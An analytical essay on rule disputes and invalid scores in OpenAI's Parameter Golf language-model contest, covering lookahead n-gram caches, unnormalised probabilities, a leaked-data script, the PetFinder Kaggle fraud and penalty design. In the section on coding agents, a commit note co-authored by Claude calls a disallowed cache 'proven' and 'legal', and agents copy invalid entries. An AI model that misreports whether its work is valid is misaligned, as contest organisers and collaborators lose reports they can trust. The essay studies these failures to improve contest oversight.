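Each entrant had to train a small language model to predict ordinary web text. The model reads the text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. If the token that really comes next had probability *p*, the scorer charges log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and about 6.6 bits for 0.01. The score is:

bits per byte = total bits charged / number of bytes in the text

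Lower scores are better. A model that treats all 256 possible bytes as equally likely scores 8, as leon2k2k2k explains in *Parameter Golf*, a participant's history of the contest. OpenAI's starting model scored 1.2244. In *Parameter Golf*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) analysed all 2,037 pull requests and put the best verified score within the deadline at 1.058.

The contest's FAQ, *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, sets exact limits. The code and compressed model could total at most 16,000,000 bytes. Training had to finish within 10 minutes on eight H100 graphics processors, and evaluation within another 10. A new record had to beat the old one by 0.005 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), with enough runs to show the improvement was very unlikely to be luck.

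The FAQ was vaguer about computing done before the official run. It said that "there is no perfectly clean line" and that runs "not in the spirit of the challenge" could be disqualified. Entrants could tune ordinary training settings, but they could not try thousands of random seeds and quietly report the best. They could ask questions without penalty before submitting. But the FAQ also encouraged "aggressive, creative" strategies for evaluation, so an entrant who followed that advice could still risk disqualification under the other answer.

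The official terms let OpenAI resolve any ambiguity "in its sole discretion", and entrants gave up the right to claim that the rules were ambiguous. The terms also barred submissions generated by "a macro, bot, or other automated means". A broad reading of that rule could have excluded much of the field, since most entrants mentioned using AI coding agents, which OpenAI welcomed.

### Scores a tenth of the baseline

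In late March, entrants began to add n-gram caches to their models. An n-gram is a run of *n* tokens. As the program works through the test text, it counts which tokens have followed which phrases and uses the counts to adjust the model's next prediction. The idea is reasonable because web pages repeat cookie notices and menus almost word for word. The table of counts starts empty, so it uses none of the 16 megabytes.

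The scores claimed by aamodbhatt (2026) in *Record*, RoyiRa (2026) in *Record*, and Idan3011 (2026) in *Phrase Cache + N-gram Backoff + EMA-GPU* were extraordinary.

| Entrant | Opened | Ordinary evaluation | Claimed with the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| aamodbhatt | March 26 | 1.160 | 0.118 |
| RoyiRa | March 26 | 1.127 | 0.100 |
| Idan3011 | March 27 | 1.148 | 0.392 |

Another entry, also opened on March 27, had a claimed score of 0.00000035 bits per byte. The test text is about 151 million bytes long, so achieving that score would require storing all of it in about 53 bits, less space than seven letters take up.

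RoyiRa's entry met every numerical limit. It trained for 582 of the permitted 600 seconds, took at most 593.3 seconds to evaluate, and was 15,737,937 bytes in size. According to its checklist, it also scored each token exactly once and learned only from text it had already scored.

### The ruling of late March

An OpenAI organizer rejected both March 26 entries within about two days, for different reasons. aamodbhatt's program rescored early passages once its table had filled up. The organizer wrote that the second pass was evaluating "tokens you've trained on in the first" and closed the entry "for now".

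RoyiRa's entry failed because its hashed caches "do not renormalize correctly" and "look ahead to the target token". Both faults can be seen in a small example. Suppose a phrase has occurred ten times, and any of four tokens could come next. To save memory, the program keeps its counts in a fixed number of slots, which unrelated phrases share. A crowded slot can therefore suggest that a token has followed this phrase nine times when it never has. If the slots for all four tokens read nine, whichever token comes next will get a probability of 9/10. But the four probabilities add up to far too much:

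0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 3.6

A valid forecast has a total of 1 to share out. Dividing each 0.9 by 3.6 gives 0.25, which is what somebody who had no idea which token was coming would say. The charges are:

invalid forecast: log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.9) ≈ 0.15 bits

valid forecast: log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.25) = 2 bits

The program didn't reveal the problem because it calculated a probability only for the token that actually came next, not for the other three. leon2k2k2k compares a similar fault to answering a multiple-choice question by putting 90 per cent on each of four options.

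Idan3011 had recognized that the method could inflate probabilities and tried to correct for it. The correction raised the entry's score from 0.272 to 0.392 (lower is better), and Idan3011 described the difference as the part of the gain that came from that inflation. Another entrant reran the method with a corrected total and got 1.51, worse than the same model without a cache. Idan3011 closed the entry the same day, noting that the gains came from "a denominator error".

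The two entrants could settle this between themselves because the requirement was exact. If they had argued about the spirit of the challenge, one could have pointed to the encouragement of creative evaluation and the other to the suspicious score, and only OpenAI could have decided. An evaluator could simplify the test further by asking entrants to compress a sample of the text with their model and then restore it. Bits per byte measures how small that compressed file could be. The restoring program doesn't have the next token in advance, so a method that depends on looking it up will fail.

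By early April, participants had turned the principles into four written conditions.

| Condition | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| The forecast for a token depends only on earlier text | Looking up the true next token first |
| The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1 | Giving 0.9 to each of four tokens |
| The program scores a passage before learning from it | Training on a passage and then scoring it |
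| The program scores each token once | Returning to rescore early passages |

### Was the ruling retroactive?

Some entrants felt cheated. In *Return to the Competition*, Maio describes publishing an article on March 27 about a score of 0.9642 and learning by that evening that the organizers had "retroactively banned" the method. Maio, an independent consultant paying for computing time, had five dollars of credit left. The official leaderboard hadn't changed since March 19, so entrants couldn't use it to see which methods the organizers were accepting.

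The complaint has some merit. The FAQ encouraged bold evaluation methods, and nobody had yet written down the four conditions. But there was some warning before the ban. On March 25, a note with Maio's own code said that the legality of such caches was "still being debated", and the code left the cache off by default. The second condition was also implicit in the scoring from the first day, because a bits-per-byte score is meaningless if the probabilities don't sum to 1.

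American courts may apply a new interpretation of a criminal law to earlier conduct only if people could have foreseen it, and the same test is useful for disputed entries. In *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964), two students sat down in a drugstore's restaurant area and refused to leave. South Carolina's trespass law covered people who entered after being told not to, but the state's highest court extended it to people who stayed after being told to leave. The US Supreme Court overturned the convictions because the students could not have foreseen that interpretation.

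A contest can use the same test, but foreseeability matters much less for correcting a score than for punishing an entrant. CASC likewise removes a prover if an accidental bug makes it unsound. OpenAI's organizer removed RoyiRa's score, thanked the entrant and invited more runs. That seems right, and banning the entrant would have been unfair.

A true change of policy is different. If the organizers had decided in April to limit evaluation to five minutes, the scores of earlier entries would still have measured what they were meant to measure. The organizers should apply such a limit only to later entries or rank the two groups separately.

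### Methods the organizers allowed

The rulings left entrants considerable freedom during evaluation. The most important permitted method was test-time training, in which the model keeps learning from the test text, but only from passages it has already scored. OpenAI highlights one entry that adapted a small add-on to each document and reset it before the next. Another entry had its model write sample text, then used that text to decide how to round the model's weights. OpenAI judged both entries valid but says they needed careful review.

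Sliding-window evaluation was simpler. The starting program cut the text into blocks of 1,024 tokens and scored each block separately, so the model had almost no context for the first tokens of each block. Entrants instead moved the window forward 64 tokens at a time, which gave every scored token at least 960 tokens of context. According to Paudel and Sheshappanavar, this improved the score by 0.032 without changing the model. leon2k2k2k reports that at least one n-gram method was also still in use at the end, after entrants removed the parts that looked at the next token.

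Later entrants treated these decisions as binding, although the organizers had never formally said they were. An April entry listed in CodeSOTA's *PR #1413 · SP8192 + QK-Gain 5 + Legal Score-First TTT* says that its training method "follows the PR #549 precedent" and lists what it leaves out, including n-gram caches.

A clear refusal could also lead to a better method. Some entrants converted all text to lower case, so that the model wouldn't need separate tokens for "the", "The" and "THE". The contest ruled this out because it destroys information that the model is supposed to predict. Another entrant then kept that information by storing the capitals as extra tokens, so that "The NASA" became "TITLE the ALLCAPS nasa". This method spread widely.

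### What the four conditions left open

In early April, Maio returned with free computing credits and a method called SLOT. It keeps the trained model fixed and adjusts a small set of extra numbers for each window of text. In its usual form, it fits them to the same 96 tokens it then scores. With more adjustment steps, Maio's score fell from 0.946 to 0.864 and then to 0.741.

This breaks the first condition, as another entrant had already shown. Maio also tried a permitted version that adjusted the numbers using only earlier text. It scored 1.178, compared with 1.160 for the model without SLOT, where lower is better. Maio describes this as keeping about 5 per cent of the benefit, but on these figures the permitted version made the score slightly worse.

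Maio had a still lower score, 0.663, but did not submit it, calling it "too aggressive" while admitting to not knowing where the line was. That uncertainty seems to have made Maio hold back, but only after submitting the version that scored 0.741, which had the same fault. A rule based on which tokens a method reads is much more useful than one based on how aggressive the method feels.

The second condition was also ambiguous. It required probabilities to sum to 1 but didn't specify whether this meant over tokens or over bytes. In April, several entries claimed scores between 0.85 and about 1.01 by combining a language model with an older compression method that predicts single bytes. *Legality clarification*, a public request for a ruling, pointed out that these entries were legal under one of the two readings. Its author had no stake in the entries but wanted an answer either way, to save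 "a lot of agent-cycles" before the deadline.

leon2k2k2k, in *PPM-D byte-level scoring is not a valid probability distribution*, explains why the byte reading matters, building on another participant's argument. To combine the two forecasts, the entries spread a token's cost evenly over its bytes, so a two-byte token with probability 0.25 counted as two bytes with probability √0.25 = 0.5 each. Suppose that two such tokens start with the letter *a*, and that a one-byte token, *b*, has the remaining probability of 0.5. The forecast for the next byte is then:

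*a*: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0

*b*: 0.5

The total is 1.5. In tests on a real model, the compression method appeared to improve the score from 1.083 to 1.032, but with valid byte probabilities it worsened the score to 1.121. One of the entries leon2k2k2k criticized was their own.

The request for a ruling was still open on April 30, the last day of the contest. None of these entries reached the verified leaderboard, where no score was below 1.0, but the entrants had spent days on a method without being able to find out whether it was allowed.

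### Agents that copied invalid entries

Coding agents made mistakes spread faster. OpenAI reports that when an invalid entry got an unusually strong score, other agents sometimes copied the idea and continued "down the same invalid path". The page for RoyiRa's entry has an example. After the organizer disallowed the entry, somebody added its phrase cache to another project on March 28. The accompanying note, which lists Anthropic's Claude as co-author, describes the technique as "proven" and "legal".

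Agents can respond to rulings just as quickly. On March 29, an agent on another project recorded that the organizer had closed all the cache entries it was building on. It switched to two other entries and noted that one of them had been accepted. The difference may depend on whether anyone had told the agent to check an entry's status before copying it.

OpenAI couldn't inspect every submission by hand, so during the contest its staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to build a triage bot that watched for new submissions and flagged some for human review. OpenAI hasn't published how often the bot missed an invalid entry or flagged a valid one. Participants also built review tools, which OpenAI thinks helped less experienced entrants avoid common mistakes.

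A mistake on the last day came from a data preparation script that many entrants had copied, not from clever evaluation. The test used documents 0 to 49,999, so training should have started at document 50,000, but the script started at 10,000 by default. Models trained on its output had already seen 40,000 of the 50,000 test documents. leon2k2k2k recounts that several entries claimed scores as low as 1.043, when the best clean score was 1.0576. The contest disqualified many entries, although most of those entrants hadn't known about the error. The person at the top with 1.043 had found and fixed the bug eight days earlier, but it returned the same day.

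Invalid scores can mislead people long after a contest ends. Paudel and Sheshappanavar compared entries to see which techniques worked. They excluded 48 scores below 0.9 as suspected leaks and kept 1,430, most of them self-reported. Among the 429 entries below 1.10, those using a form of n-gram prediction scored 0.080 lower on average, the largest difference for any technique. They conclude that n-gram methods do improve strong models. But a score such as Maio's 0.9642 would have passed the filter, so the difference may partly reflect the fault that the organizers had ruled against in March.

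### A procedure for disputes

Before submitting, entrants should be able to describe a method and get a public answer, by a fixed deadline, on whether it is allowed. Parameter Golf let entrants ask without penalty but didn't promise an answer, and even a week's delay matters in a six-week contest. A bot could answer questions that earlier rulings clearly cover and pass the rest to a person.

The panel should publish its reasons with each ruling. In its March ruling on caches, the panel needed only a few lines to name two faults that entrants could look for in their own code. If it had instead written "Not in the spirit of the challenge", entrants would have learned only that this cache was unwelcome. They might have renamed it, or dropped a valid method because it resembled a banned one.

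A ruling should also bind the panel in later cases until the panel announces a change. Otherwise entrants who follow an earlier ruling, as one did with "the PR #549 precedent", can only guess whether it still applies. The contest could keep all its rulings in one file beside the code, where agents will find it. It could also put the status of a rejected entry in its title, as Idan3011 did voluntarily by adding "[Closed]".

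Before imposing a penalty, the panel should send the entrant its evidence and allow time for a reply. It can mark the score as disputed in the meantime. These provisions could be drafted as:

> The panel will publicly answer questions about proposed methods within three days. An answer binds the panel until it publishes a change, which applies only to later entries. The panel may remove an invalid score at any time. It may penalize an entrant only for breaking a rule or ruling that was public when the entry was made, and only after sending the entrant the evidence and allowing seven days for a reply.

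Keeping the promise to answer within three days could take a lot of work when hundreds of entries arrive in a day. If the panel misses the deadline, it should still be able to remove the entrant's score, but it should not punish the entrant. An entrant could also get approval by describing a method misleadingly, so an answer should cover only the method as described.

### The PetFinder prize

The most serious breach of this kind was deliberate. PetFinder.my, a Malaysian animal-welfare website, ran a contest on the platform Kaggle that ended in 2019. Entrants had to predict from a pet's online profile how quickly the pet would find a home, so that shelters could write better profiles. A team called Bestpetting won the first prize of $10,000, out of $25,000 in total prizes.

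Benjamin Minixhofer, who had come sixth, later volunteered to help deploy the winning program on the website and found that it contained answers to the test. The organizers had kept the final test data private, but the pets had come from a public website, and the team had apparently collected the outcomes there. The team had disguised the answers in the data that the program loaded. The program used them for only about one pet in ten, enough to win without a suspiciously perfect score.

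Kaggle announced its decision in January 2020, many months after the contest. It removed the team from the ranking and permanently banned one member, a highly ranked competitor whom it identified as the key person behind the fraud. That person apologized publicly, promised to return the prize money, and lost their job at the AI company H2O.ai.

No reading of the rules could have excused this, and the disguise is strong evidence that its author knew that. The case also shows that keeping test questions secret may not be enough if the answers are public. Kaggle already had the winning code, but nobody discovered the fraud until someone tried to make the program work for real users. A contest with prizes could routinely have a rival or an outside engineer rebuild the winning entry before it pays the winner.

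### Matching the penalty to the evidence

Four measures have been used in the cases so far, from a note beside a score to a permanent ban.

| Measure | Case | Evidence of the breach | Warning beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the result | SPEC and Intel's compiler | The committee's finding, with few details published | A general standard |
| Remove the score | Parameter Golf's caches | Probabilities that don't sum to 1 | Implicit in the scoring, but not yet written as a condition |
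| Ban for a fixed time | Baidu's 12 months | Server records | A numerical limit on the server's page |
| Withdraw the prize and ban permanently | PetFinder | Hidden answers in the code | Obvious to anyone, as the disguise shows |

Strong evidence that a score is invalid is enough to remove it, even if the entrant had no warning and did nothing wrong, as with the faulty data script. A ban punishes the entrant, so it requires both strong evidence and a clear warning. If the evidence is weaker, as when a panel merely suspects that a method is too narrow, the panel can mark the score instead. A mark lets readers decide how much to trust the score, and the panel can easily withdraw it.

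How strong the evidence has to be depends on the harm of each kind of mistake. If *W* is the harm of acting against an innocent entrant and *S* is the harm of sparing a guilty one, the panel should act only if the probability of a breach is above:

*W* / (*W* + *S*)

Suppose, with invented figures, that sparing a guilty entrant does harm equal to 20 hours of work. Wrongly marking a result does 10 hours of harm, wrongly removing it does 30, and wrongly banning an entrant for a year does 180. The panel should then mark a result if it is at least 33 per cent sure of a breach, remove it at 60 per cent, and impose the ban only at 90 per cent. Few panels can estimate such probabilities well, but the order of the thresholds doesn't depend on the exact figures.

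Taking back a prize is rarely enough to deter deliberate cheating. If organizers catch one in four cheaters, someone who cheats to win $10,000 and must return it if caught still gains $7,500 on average. Removing that gain would take a further $30,000 penalty for those caught. A contest can't usually fine people, but a long ban can cost that much to a professional whose career depends on a ranking.

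Severe penalties would make honest entrants too cautious when it is unclear what is banned, and would be unfair to people who had copied an error in good faith. In the Parameter Golf data leak, permanent bans would have punished many entrants who had trusted a shared script, including the person who first repaired it. A panel can reserve long bans for breaches that entrants concealed, such as by disguising answers or using extra accounts. It should also find out who was responsible, as Kaggle did when it banned one person instead of the whole team.
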